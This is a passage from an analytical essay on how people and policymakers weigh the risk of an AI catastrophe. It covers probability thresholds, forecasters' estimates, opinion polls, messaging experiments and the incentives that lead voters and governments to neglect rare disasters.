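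In 1777 the French naturalist Buffon suggested treating any probability below 1 in 10,000 as zero, because he thought a healthy man of 56 has roughly that chance of dying within a day and does not fear it. Under this rule, only the first 13 tosses of the St. Petersburg game count, and the game is worth $13. Nicholas Smith (2014) argues for a similar solution, and Bradley Monton (2019) holds that people should treat very small probabilities as zero however much is at stake.

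Monton is also concerned with Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger demands your wallet and promises a reward in return. The reward is so vast that, even multiplied by the tiny chance that the stranger is honest, it exceeds the value of the money. Someone who follows expected value must therefore hand over the wallet. This willingness to stake everything on a tiny chance of something huge is called fanaticism. Hayden Wilkinson's *Egyptology and Fanaticism* acknowledges that fanaticism is counterintuitive, but also that seemingly compelling arguments support it, so refusing to be fanatical has drawbacks too.

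Lundgren and Stefánsson have other objections to a cut-off besides their example of the thousands of towns that each ignored a one-in-a-million risk. Any exact number is arbitrary, since it is hard to explain why a chance of 1 in 1,000,000 should matter and a slightly smaller one should not. Martin Peterson, whose version they examine, replies that the boundary is vague, as it is for many useful concepts. But even a vague boundary has to move with the number of people exposed. A lifetime risk of one in a trillion looks negligible for eight billion people, but in a population of 10^20 it would mean about 100 million deaths.

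Their simplest case concerns two paints for a playground. The paints are identical except that one gives cancer to children with a very rare condition, and the chance that such a child will ever play there is below the cut-off. Anyone who ignores the risk completely must call the paints equally good, even though one is clearly better. A defender could solve this case by letting tiny probabilities break ties, but that would not work if the safer paint cost a penny more.

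These objections are strong against a fixed threshold, but Lundgren and Stefánsson deliberately leave out the infinite games, so they do not solve the puzzle that made people want a threshold. In *Can the Normic de minimis Expected Utility Theory save the de minimis Principle?* (2023), they also reject the philosopher Martin Smith's version, in which a risk is negligible when it would be sufficiently *abnormal*, whatever its probability.

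The principle of ignoring tiny probabilities applies to an AI catastrophe only if its probability is tiny. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) answers the comparison with Pascal's mugging by pointing out that the probabilities people claim for AI disaster are very far from tiny. Those estimates may be wrong, but anyone who wants to ignore the risk on this principle must first show that they are much too high.

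Whether a risk falls below Buffon's limit depends on the period here too, as it does for drivers who judge one trip at a time. A 0.38% chance of extinction between late 2022 and 2100 is 38 times the limit, but spread evenly over the years it is about 1 in 20,000 a year, which is below the limit. Applying the limit to individual actions creates a similar problem. One grant for safety research might lower the chance of catastrophe by one in a billion, so each donor could dismiss their own contribution even if all the grants together made a real difference.

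### What forecasters and AI specialists estimate

The 0.38% figure comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The participants were 80 superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events, and 89 experts, some of them specialists in AI. They made forecasts and tried to change each other's minds. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) give the estimates for human extinction through AI by 2100 in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*.

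| Group | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI specialists | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | close to 0% | 0.38% | 1% |

The medians differ by a factor of eight. The specialists disagree even more among themselves, with the most worried quarter giving estimates at least 48 times those of the least worried quarter. Few people changed their minds, although the organisers paid them for persuading others. The forecasters finished a month before ChatGPT came out, so the table is better evidence of how much informed people can disagree than of what they would say today.

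To find the causes of the disagreement, the Forecasting Research Institute then brought together 22 people in April and May 2023, half of them "concerned" about AI and half sceptical (*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*). The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. Neither group's estimate moved much towards the other's. Rosenberg and colleagues later published the study in a journal as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025).

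The two groups were much closer about the distant future. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) emphasises that even some sceptics thought there was a real chance of catastrophe within 1,000 years. The median sceptic put the chance that AI would do humanity severe harm over that period at 30%, and the median concerned participant put it at 40%. Severe harm included a large fall in population or wellbeing as well as extinction. Still, many sceptics seem to think a disaster is possible but doubt that it will come soon. The lack of a precedent has little bearing on whether one is possible, since these sceptics would presumably expect no precedent for decades either way.

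Koçak and colleagues also trace the dispute over existential risk mainly to forecasts and beliefs about cause and effect, and less to values. Evidence can change a forecast more easily than a value, which gives some reason for hope. But Narayanan and Kapoor note that many of the disagreements in the institute's study came from differences in worldview that go well beyond AI, and one new result about AI is unlikely to resolve those.

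### Are the numbers too unreliable to use?

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should disregard all of these probabilities. They write that if two people announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, nobody would act on it without seeing the evidence. They identify three ways to justify a probability to someone who doubts it, and argue that each fails for AI.

One way to estimate a probability is to count similar cases, as car insurers do. There are none for extinction through AI. Forecasters have tried using the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as comparisons, but Narayanan and Kapoor say that none of these shows whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

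Another way to estimate the probability of an unprecedented event is to calculate it from a theory. This works for asteroids, although no one has watched a very large one hit the Earth. Astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts, and they use the relation between size and frequency to estimate how often a huge one hits. Data from nuclear tests help to show how big an asteroid would have to be to darken the sky and ruin farming worldwide. We can therefore have good grounds for assigning a probability to an unprecedented event if smaller events of the same kind follow a known pattern. Nobody has found such a pattern linking the small failures of AI systems to a catastrophe.

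That leaves personal judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor show that we cannot use a forecaster's record to judge their skill at estimating very small probabilities. They imagine two forecasters, one who always knows the true probability and another who is equally good but never gives a probability below 1%. The second would overstate a one-in-a-million risk ten thousandfold. Being 95% sure of detecting that the first is better would take about 100 million forecasts with one common scoring method and about a trillion with another.

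Skeptics suspect that the published estimates are too high. People who believe that AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. One popular scoring method also gives forecasters an infinite penalty if they say 0% and the event happens, so uncertain forecasters have a reason to choose the higher end of their range. These suspicions are reasonable, though nobody has measured the bias. They apply only weakly to the superforecasters' estimates, which are already low. The scoring penalty also gives forecasters little reason to raise their estimates of extinction, because nobody would be left to apply it.

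Narayanan and Kapoor also say that if governments use any of these figures, they should prefer the superforecasters', because trained forecasters outperformed subject experts in past research. This advice is hard to reconcile with their argument that skill at predicting elections is no evidence of skill at predicting an AI catastrophe.

Their strongest point is that a government restricting what people may do owes them a justification they can examine, and a forecaster's estimate of a 3% risk is not one. They therefore put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions, and recommend policies that would be worthwhile even if the risk were negligible. They oppose restricting AI development and think doing so would probably increase the danger.

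One reader replied under the essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would make it worse, and governments should also check that their policies would do well if the risk were high. This seems right, because rejecting every estimate is not the same as estimating the risk at zero, and a government that does nothing has still made a choice. *Big Bang, Low Bar* argues that when a decision cannot wait, rough and disputed expert judgments are all there is to work with. It compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose engineers warned of disaster before its fatal launch in 1986. They also had no large statistical trials to support their warnings.

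How much the unreliability matters depends on the decision. Suppose a safety programme costs $10 billion and would reduce the chance of human extinction from AI by one hundredth of its current value. The table counts only the eight billion people alive today.

| Chance of extinction | Expected lives saved | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|
| 3% (AI specialists' median) | 2,400,000 | about $4,200 |
| 0.38% (superforecasters' median) | 304,000 | about $33,000 |
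| One in a million | 80 | $125 million |

American regulators routinely accept costs of several million dollars to prevent one death. By that standard, the programme would be a bargain at either group's median estimate and a waste of money if the probability were one in a million. The disagreement between specialists and superforecasters therefore makes no difference to this decision, though it could matter a great deal to a decision to halt AI development, which would cost vastly more.

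The weakest number in the example's table is the assumed reduction of one hundredth. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that policymakers need to know what an intervention would change, and can't learn this from an overall probability of doom. It is easy to describe what happens if nobody acts to stop an asteroid, but AI has no such baseline, because companies already work to make their systems controllable in order to sell them.

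## Is an AI catastrophe especially prone to being underweighted?

Nobody has lived through an AI catastrophe, an all-out nuclear war or the impact of a giant asteroid. If a missing precedent were enough to make people neglect a danger, they would neglect all three. Whether AI is a special case depends on how it differs from other dangers, and on whether those differences affect what people believe, how worried they are and what they do.

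### How does AI compare with other dangers?

Some features of AI could lead people to underweight the risk of a catastrophe. There has been no smaller AI catastrophe to help people imagine a larger one, and it takes several steps to explain how software could kill everyone. People also use AI every day, mostly without harm. Other factors could have the opposite effect. Films and novels have shown machines turning on their makers for decades, people can blame the companies or the machines themselves, and many find it frightening to lose control to something cleverer than they are.

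The table gives rough descriptions of five dangers and results from two polls of Americans. In April 2023, YouGov asked people how concerned they were that each danger would end the human race. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 1,128 people chose up to three dangers as the most likely causes of human extinction.

| Danger | Closest past event | How easy to picture | Daily benefits | Someone to blame | Concerned, 2023 | Among likeliest causes, 2025 |
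|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Hiroshima and Nagasaki | Easy | Few | Governments | 66% | 55% |
| Pandemic | Covid-19, 1918 influenza | Easy | None | Usually nobody | 53% | 26% |
| Climate change | Recent heatwaves and floods | Harder, because gradual | Many, from fossil fuels | Almost everyone | 52% | 34% |
| Asteroid impact | None in human history | Easy | None | Nobody | 37% | 22% |
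| AI | None | Hard | Many | Companies, machines | 46% | 16% |

AI and asteroids, the two dangers without a past event that people could remember, come last in both polls. We would expect this if precedents matter, but the five dangers differ in so many ways that we can't tell which difference is responsible. People may also have good reasons to think nuclear war is more likely.

In one poll, more people were concerned about AI than about asteroids, but in another, fewer people counted AI than asteroids among the most likely causes of extinction. Opinion may have changed in the 28 months between the polls. If it did not, people fear AI more than they would be expected to from how likely they think it is to cause extinction, as one would expect of a danger that inspires dread.

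Experts give AI a much larger share of the risk. Coleman and colleagues cite a survey in which 80 experts on extinction risks gave a median estimate of 6% for the chance of human extinction from all causes this century. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, AI specialists gave a median estimate of 3% for extinction through AI alone. These medians come from different groups, so their ratio isn't a reliable measure of AI's share of the risk. But if they are even roughly right, AI is among the largest extinction risks, and Americans underestimate it relative to other dangers.

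Having a precedent does not guarantee lasting attention. In March 2020, as Covid-19 spread, 79% of Americans called infectious disease a major threat to their country. Security Magazine's *Americans See Spread of Disease as Top International Threat* notes that this was 27 percentage points more than during the 2014 Ebola outbreak in West Africa. According to Pew Research Center, the share fell by seven points between 2022 and March 2025. Concern about most other threats fell too, so fading memories of the pandemic may not be the whole explanation.

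Climate change shows that people can disagree about a danger even when they share plenty of examples of it. In the 2025 YouGov poll, 56% of Democrats but 12% of Republicans named it among the most likely causes of extinction. The parties differed much less on AI, which 12% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans named.

### Does everyday use make AI seem safe?

In the button-pressing experiments, a run of safe choices made people discount a later warning. Daily use of chatbots might make people complacent in the same way. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) describes a related pattern that researchers have found for many technologies, in which people tend to think that useful ones are safe.

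So far, polls show little sign of complacency. Yahoo/YouGov (2025) polled 1,770 American adults in October 2025. Of those who had used a chatbot, 85% found chatbots helpful, but 47% of the whole sample expected AI to have a mostly negative effect on humanity, and only 10% expected a mostly positive one. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026), 67% had used AI at least a few times in the past month, yet 42% expected it to harm the United States over the next decade and only 17% expected it to help. Gallup (2026) found that the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31% to 39% in a year, returning to about its 2023 level.

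These questions cover every kind of harm, and many people are probably thinking of work. Quinnipiac University (2026) found in March that 70% of respondents expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, up from 56% in April 2025. Someone can find a chatbot helpful and fear for their job without thinking about loss of control. To find out whether safe use changes people's view of catastrophe, researchers would have to follow the same people as they start using AI and ask them each year how probable they think a catastrophe is. Everyday use could also reduce action without reducing worry, because people who depend on a tool have a reason to oppose restrictions on it.

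People do seem to think the danger is greater for others than for themselves. In the Yahoo/YouGov survey, 32% expected AI to have a mostly negative effect on their own lives, 15 points fewer than expected the same for humanity. University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found a similar gap in October 2025: 48.6% of American adults called AI very or extremely risky for society, but 34.7% said the same about its risk to the average American. Human extinction would kill everyone, so people with these views are probably thinking mostly of lesser harms.

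### Have films made people too afraid?

Some people suspect that science fiction leads the public to overestimate the danger. *The Terminator* and *The Matrix* could have made an AI takeover seem more likely, just as Tversky and Kahneman suspected that a film about accidental nuclear war made such a war seem more likely. Brauner and colleagues mention a related argument that experts' public warnings may draw attention to existential risks that are based more on expert discussion than on actual incidents.

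The 2025 YouGov poll is evidence against a simple version of this charge, that people believe in a danger just because they have seen it on a screen. When given a list of possible causes of extinction, only 3% of Americans chose a zombie apocalypse and 2% an alien invasion, though films have shown both at least as often as hostile machines. AI was chosen by 16%, close to the figure for volcanoes and tsunamis (15%) and a little above that for the bees dying out (11%). Films may still influence people who have other reasons to take a danger seriously, such as seeing computers become more capable every year.

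Fiction might also make people *underestimate* the risk. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that killer robots and charismatic heroes give audiences the impression that an AI takeover belongs with superhero villains and has nothing to do with politics. They offer no experiment to support this. Researchers could test both ideas by showing some people a film about hostile AI and others an unrelated film, then asking them all to estimate the risk some weeks later.

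News coverage has not been uniformly alarming either. Brauner and colleagues cite an analysis of three decades of *New York Times* articles about AI, which found more positive coverage than negative. A later study found that newspaper headlines became more negative after the release of ChatGPT.

An AI catastrophe has never happened, so people could hardly have learned about it except from stories and experts. Their reliance on these sources doesn't show that their worry is excessive.

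### High belief and low priority

Most people do not seem to round the chance of an AI catastrophe down to zero. In the Yahoo/YouGov survey, 53% said AI was very or somewhat likely to destroy humanity at some point, and 63% thought it would probably become so advanced that humans could no longer control it. In YouGov's 2023 poll, only 10% thought it was impossible for AI to end the human race.

These beliefs may not be very firm. In the Yahoo/YouGov survey, 61% also thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence. Since 63% expected an AI too advanced to control, at least 24% must have expected both. The two views are compatible, because a machine doesn't have to be smarter than people to escape their control, but some respondents were probably agreeing with whatever sounded plausible. The survey also set no deadline and offered no "not sure" option, so people without an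 opinion had to pick a side or skip the question.

A later poll got a much lower figure. In The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), 27% of 3,008 registered voters said AI was likely to cause human extinction.

Even 27% is high by the standard of AI researchers' estimates. In a 2023 survey, their median estimate for extinction or permanent disempowerment was 5%, although a minority with much higher estimates raised the average to 16.2%. Someone who calls extinction likely presumably means more than 5%. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) collects individual estimates from 10–20% for the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton to 99.99% for Roman Yampolskiy, and the public's figures would look less excessive beside these. Yann LeCun, by contrast, considers an AI catastrophe much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Hinton says that anyone who gives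 such a number is making a wild guess.

Many people are also worried, and they support action when a pollster suggests it. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) surveyed 1,007 likely voters in June and found that 56% were more concerned about AI's risks than excited about its growth, while 18% were more excited. It also found that 84% wanted Congress to make sure that someone addresses the risk of losing control of AI. The institute campaigns for AI regulation, and the answers in its survey depended heavily on the options offered. When the alternative was a data centre built under no AI-specific rules, 57% of voters preferred to ban it from their area, but only 38% did when the alternative came with safeguards.

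But few people treat AI as a leading political issue. In The Argument's poll, 6% of voters named it as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought AI would probably cause extinction but did not put it in their top two. Only about 2% of all voters both expected extinction and put AI in their top two, or roughly 7% of those who expected extinction. Among everyone else, about 5% put AI in their top two. Rounding makes these numbers imprecise, but expecting AI to wipe out humanity seems to have had little to do with ranking it as a top issue.

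Some of these voters may expect extinction only in the distant future, or doubt that any politician can prevent it. Others may not have meant their answers very seriously. But those who really think AI will probably cause extinction within their lifetimes, and that governments could make it less likely, are giving the risk too little weight by their own estimates.

In 2023, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research and advocacy group, published a statement calling for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. When the research organisation Rethink Priorities surveyed Americans about the statement, 59% agreed with it. Its report *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* found that people who disagreed often said other problems were more important or more immediate. About 23% rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction,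 and 9% thought AI would remain under human control. So people can give AI risk a low priority because they think other problems are more urgent, even if they don't rule out a catastrophe.

None of these polls proves that the gap between belief and priority is specific to AI, because they don't show how many people who expect a nuclear war rank it among their top issues. Coleman and colleagues found a similar gap for extinction from any cause among both American and Chinese respondents. The median Chinese respondent put the chance of extinction this century at 15%, but thought it would have to reach 40% before preventing it became the highest priority. The gap may apply to any extreme danger that has not yet disrupted people's lives.

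### Do warnings of extinction move people to act?

Trippenbach and colleagues tested which messages about AI would make Americans most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. In October 2025 they wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes, and recruited 1,063 people. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four randomly selected messages and chose the most and least compelling. A typical respondent saw each message three or four times.

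Messages about jobs scored highest on average, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, while those about inequality and mental health did poorly. Messages about existential risk came last overall, and their best result was fourth place, among people aged 18 to 24.

The method measures only how the messages compare. One theme would finish last whether every message would move many people to sign a petition or none would. The researchers also recorded what respondents *said* would persuade them, but didn't check whether anyone signed anything. In their focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected their own job prospects with political action, so even the winning theme might not lead many people to act.

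Three messages are also a small sample of the possible messages on a theme. One unpopular message, about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real, lowered the average for the mental health theme. The same could happen to any theme, though existential risk did badly in almost every demographic group.

Trippenbach and colleagues work in advocacy and communication, at the Seismic Foundation, the campaign agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations. They say that warnings about extinction moved them, so they had no obvious motive to make that theme look weak. But communication professionals have an interest in concluding that the cause needs better messages.

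Their article also draws on the Seismic Foundation's June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries (the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland). Respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. When asked about particular effects, 57% were concerned about jobs and 60% about human relationships. Only 31% were confident that AI would benefit humanity. The article argues that most people see AI as one of many forces making their lives less secure, rather than as a separate issue.

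It also cites polls in which about 60% of people are concerned about losing control of AI, and finds no strong evidence that worry about extinction is growing. However, YouGov (2025) reported that concern about AI ending the human race was more common among Americans in mid-2025 than in March. Many people are already worried, so the main difficulty may be turning worry into action.

### Three explanations for the weak response

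Trippenbach and colleagues give three psychological reasons why warnings of extinction might fail, but acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that any of them applies to AI.

They suggest that people avoid reminders of their own death, and reject or play down messages that contain them. This idea comes from terror management theory, which holds that such reminders make people cling to their existing worldview. The explanation fits poorly with their own results. Messages about weapons of mass destruction also remind people of death, yet they did better than messages about extinction. Messages about children did very well, and focus groups often linked that theme to teenagers who had died by suicide after using chatbots. Nuclear war also tops YouGov's lists, so people are evidently willing to think about some ways of dying.

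Exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate how much something will grow if it keeps doubling, is another possible explanation. A quantity that doubles every year will be 1,024 times as large after ten years, but someone who extends the first year's increase in a straight line expects it to be only 11 times as large. The bias is well established, and it could make people think that dangerous AI is further away than it is. But this explanation depends on AI's relevant abilities continuing to grow exponentially, which people dispute. It also can't be the main reason for inaction among the 63% who told Yahoo/YouGov that AI would probably escape human control.

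The self-reference effect best fits the results of the message test. People remember information better when they can connect it with themselves, and Trippenbach and colleagues think they also engage with it more readily. Almost everyone has worked or knows a child, but nobody has experienced an AI takeover. Few Americans have personal experience of weapons of mass destruction either, but messages about them did moderately well. The researchers attribute this to current concern about global security, which suggests that news coverage of a danger can partly make up for a lack of personal experience.

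Respondents may also have doubted that their own action would help. Coleman and colleagues found that 92% of their first American sample thought humanity could do something to reduce the risk of extinction. Another sample rated governments' ability to meaningfully reduce that risk at 5.8 on a scale from 1 to 7, but a typical citizen's at 3.0. Someone who accepts all the claims in a petition about extinction may still think signing it is futile. Researchers could test this by asking people how much difference they thought their signature would make and checking whether their answers predicted their choice of message.

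### Is extinction much worse than near-extinction?

So far the comparison has been about how likely people think a catastrophe is and how much they care about it. They might also underweight the risk by misjudging its size. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber asked people to compare three outcomes:

- no catastrophe
- a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity
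- a catastrophe that kills everyone

Most participants ranked no catastrophe as best, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people as worse, and one that kills everyone as worst. The researchers then asked those participants whether the difference between no catastrophe and 80% dying was greater than the difference between 80% and 100% dying. Only 23% of the British sample thought the second difference was greater.

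The majority was right if only immediate deaths count. The first catastrophe kills 6.4 billion of the eight billion people alive, and killing everyone adds another 1.6 billion. But survivors could rebuild, while extinction would prevent every later generation from existing. Derek Parfit, the philosopher who devised the original version of this comparison, thought this made the step from 6.4 billion deaths to extinction much worse than the first step.

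Schubert and colleagues changed the description to find out why most people disagreed with Parfit. The table gives the share of people who thought the step to 100% was greater, among those who ranked the outcomes in the expected order.

| Version | British sample | American sample |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras die instead of humans | 44% | 35% |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% |
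| Reminder to consider long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| Survivors' descendants have a very long and happy future | 77% | 67% |

People seem to focus on the immediate victims and give little thought to the future unless reminded of it. Every difference from the original was statistically significant except the one for sterility in the American sample. Among 28 people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause, 86% chose the step to extinction without a reminder.

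Whether this is underweighting depends on how much future generations matter. Someone who counts only people alive today is not wrong to treat extinction as somewhat worse than near-extinction. But the reminder contained no surprising facts, so the people it influenced may not have thought about the future before.

This tendency would apply to any cause of extinction, including nuclear war and asteroids. It might matter more for AI if people neglect outcomes in which nobody dies but humanity permanently loses control. The study didn't test that case. The sterility versions suggest that people can recognise a great loss without immediate deaths, but losing control of government and the economy is harder to picture than being unable to have children.

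In another part of the study, American participants said that reducing the risk of extinction was more important to fund than areas of government such as education and health care, with an average rating of 5.4 on a seven-point scale. The later American sample that ranked eight issues put extinction sixth. People seem to give extinction more weight when a question focuses on it than when they rank it alongside familiar problems.

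### Can a story or an argument replace a precedent?

The 1983 television film *The Day After* showed ordinary Americans living and dying after a nuclear attack on Kansas, something their country had never experienced. Trippenbach and colleagues list it among films that raised the salience of an issue, meaning how highly people rank it among important problems.

That seems to contradict their claim that people can't engage with an unprecedented danger. They reply that nuclear war was not remote from experience in 1983. Schools taught children about Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and millions of people remembered the bombing of cities during the Second World War. They think the film reminded viewers of a precedent. This is plausible but hard to test with one film. Most Americans alive in 1983 had been born after the war, and the mainland United States had not been bombed the way Europe and Japan had.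 Many viewers must have relied on other people's memories, pictures and their own imagination.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that a group of forecasters published in 2025, is the closest equivalent for AI. It follows the development of AI, often month by month, and in one of its endings machines kill almost everyone. Trippenbach and colleagues say that it got brief media attention but did not engage the public, because readers lack an intuitive feel for the exponential growth it describes. Their evidence is mostly that few people searched Google for "AI extinction" or, until the chatbot suicides were in the news in August 2025, for "AI regulation". Search figures are volatile and are weak evidence of what the scenario's readers came to believe. Even if the scenario had persuaded everyone, it would not necessarily have given them an accurate view of the risk, because people can judge a detailed story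 more probable than a less detailed version of it (the conjunction fallacy).

Direct argument has a measured effect, at least in the short term. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* describes the Harvard event in March 2026 at which the audience's median estimate rose. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin of Harvard then raised objections in a moderated conversation, and the audience asked questions. The study matched survey answers from before and after the event for 89 of the roughly 180 people who attended.

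The rise in the median from 50% to 70% makes the change look larger than it was. People chose from seven ranges, and the study used the middle of each range as its value, so the median rose by only one range, from 40–60% to 60–80%. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 did not change their answer, 29 raised it and six lowered it. Among the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their answer and none lowered it. None of the ten self-described experts raised their answer, and two lowered it.

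Newcomers may have learned something the experts already knew. They may also have given the answer they thought the organisers wanted, though the survey was anonymous. Without a control group that heard a different talk and answered the same questions twice, one can't tell how much of the change came from the arguments. Kestin and Soares, who were on stage, also wrote the study, and Soares had an interest in showing that his case persuades people.

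Before the event, 93% already agreed that reducing it should be a global priority, so that share had little room to grow, although the share who agreed *strongly* rose from 73% to 85%. An argument can evidently raise some people's estimates of an unprecedented danger within about an hour. But the second survey took place straight after the event and included no questions about what people planned to do, so nobody knows whether the new estimates lasted or led to any action.

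## Do national decision-makers make the same errors, or do they follow incentives?

Most experiments on risk used students or members of survey panels. Ministers, legislators and security officials decide whether a country restrains AI or races to build it. They might judge risks better than students because they have staff who can look up the odds, and they have long practice at choosing between bad options. If they still do too little about an AI catastrophe, they may be making the same errors as the public, or they may judge the risk well and have reasons not to act on it.

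### Do politicians judge risks better than other people?

*Nonrepresentative Representatives* (Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues, 2017) compared serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel with ordinary citizens on a set of decision tasks. One task, described in Good Authority's *This fallacy helps explain why Republicans have pursued such unpopular policies*, concerned a government small-business loan scheme that had not recovered its original investment. The 382 politicians who answered were more inclined than the 4,415 citizens to keep funding a scheme because of money already lost. The politicians also stuck more firmly to whichever policy the researchers presented as the existing one.

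Wording strongly affected the risks that politicians would take, too. In the classic test of this effect, a disease will kill 600 people unless the government acts. Most people prefer saving 200 for certain to a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. But when the same options are described as 400 certain deaths or a two-in-three chance that all 600 die, most people prefer the gamble.

These results show that politicians still make common errors of judgment. None of the tasks involved a remote or unprecedented danger, so the results do not show that politicians round small probabilities to zero. The attachment to existing policy may be the most relevant finding for AI, since a government that has let companies develop AI freely might continue to do so mainly out of habit.

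Joshua Kertzer's 2022 study of "elites" covered a wider range of decision-makers, including current and former politicians, civil servants and military officers. He collected experiments run on both elites and the public, and compared how much each group's answers changed in response to the same treatment, such as a new piece of information. The two groups differed significantly in 39 of 162 comparisons, but in only 19 (12%) after a correction for the false positives expected from so many tests.

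Guntermann and Lenz (2022), in *Replication of "Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior" by Joshua Kertzer*, dropped 23 unsuitable comparisons, such as those where the treatment was a placebo, and combined similar ones. The share in which elites and the public differed rose to 21 of 90, or 23%. More seriously, they found that only 28 treatments had a significant effect on the public and only 30 on elites, and two groups that both ignore a treatment will look alike. Among the 30 that did affect elites, 63% affected the public differently. That figure probably exaggerates the gap, because selecting cases where one group reacted strongly makes a difference more likely.

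Kertzer also compared elite and public opinion on 1,504 foreign policy questions from surveys between 1975 and 2018. The correlation ranged from 0.38 to 0.80 depending on the year, and rose to between 0.76 and 0.90 once he adjusted for demographic differences. He attributes many of the gaps in attitudes to who makes up the elite, not to their expertise (abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution, *Are the elites worse than you think?*, 2020). It therefore seems reasonable to expect officials to share many of the public's errors, though testing ministers directly on small probabilities would provide stronger evidence.

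A government's procedures can also lead it to neglect a risk that its officials personally take seriously. Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, notes that the US Supreme Court has sometimes allowed agencies to treat small, uncertain risks of disaster as zero. He also found no public regulatory assessment that tried to put a value on controlling misaligned AI.

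### Why a well-informed leader might do nothing

Phillips-Robins offers two explanations besides the psychological one. Economists point out that preventing a global disaster benefits every country, including those that pay nothing. Political scientists point out that voters will not reward a leader today for preventing a disaster decades away.

Suppose a prime minister believes there is a 5% chance that AI will cause human extinction, and has a policy that could reduce it to 4.5%. With eight billion people alive, that would save an expected 40 million lives. If the country has 1% of the world's population, 400,000 of those lives are at home, and other countries get the rest of the benefit for free. But 400,000 lives are still worth a great deal of money, so free-riding alone is a poor explanation for doing nothing. The prime minister's personal incentives might explain more, since the policy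 could lose votes now and voters wouldn't see the catastrophe it prevented.

### Do voters reward prevention?

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, used data from all 3,141 US counties and the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 to study how voters respond to spending on natural disasters. When relief spending in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points there. Spending on preparation, such as flood protection, had no detectable effect on votes.

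From 1985 to 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparation. Healy and Malhotra estimated what preparation saved by comparing it with later damage in the same counties. A 1% increase in preparation over two four-year election cycles cost $6.7 million and prevented about $49.4 million of damage in the next cycle:

$49.4 million / $6.7 million ≈ $7.37 saved per dollar

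Flood defences last longer than four years, so the full estimate includes savings from later cycles. It assumes that the defences lose 6% of their value each year and discounts future savings at 4% a year, for a total of about $15 saved per dollar spent. The margin of error is wide, with savings in the first cycle alone ranging from roughly $1.60 to $13 per dollar. The estimate is also an average, and the next project would probably save less if the government had already funded the most urgent ones.

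Voters seem shortsighted, but they may also prefer money that goes to them personally. Disaster relief won votes when it went directly to recipients such as farmers who had lost crops, but not when it paid for shared needs such as clearing debris. Almost all spending on preparation is shared, so Healy and Malhotra could not tell whether voters would reward preparation that paid them directly. The benefit of preventing an AI catastrophe would also be shared.

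Voters do sometimes support prevention soon after seeing the kind of disaster it is meant to prevent. Experts called California's levees a "ticking time bomb" in January 2005, but large-scale action came only after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans that August. In 2006 Californians approved $4.1 billion of borrowing for flood control, with 64% in favour. Healy and Malhotra also mention the heavy spending on airline security after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

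Politicians may also underestimate how much voters care about preparing for disasters. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* summarises 2022 research that found more support for preparation than legislators typically assume. This could be consistent with the election results, because people may tell a researcher they approve of prevention but not vote on that basis. If legislators are wrong about what voters want, correcting them could change policy without changing anyone's view of the danger.

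Bias and incentive are not entirely separate explanations, because a politician who wants to be re-elected has a reason to neglect the risks that voters neglect, even if the politician judges those risks perfectly.

### The tragedy of the uncommons

In a "tragedy of the commons", people who share a resource such as a fishery each gain by taking more, and together they ruin it. Wiener (2016), in *The Tragedy of the Uncommons*, describes a different problem, the mismanagement of rare catastrophic risks. Communities that share a fishery can learn from experience. Wiener had argued in 2005, in the *Book Reviews* of a policy journal, that signs of scarcity such as rising prices give people time to change their behaviour, while a rare catastrophe may strike without warning.

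Wiener identifies three main causes of neglect:

- the unavailability heuristic: people overlook dangers of which they can recall no example
- mass numbing: people's concern does not grow in proportion to the number of victims
- underdeterrence: the threat of punishment does not restrain those who create the risk, since the disaster could destroy the courts and governments that would punish them

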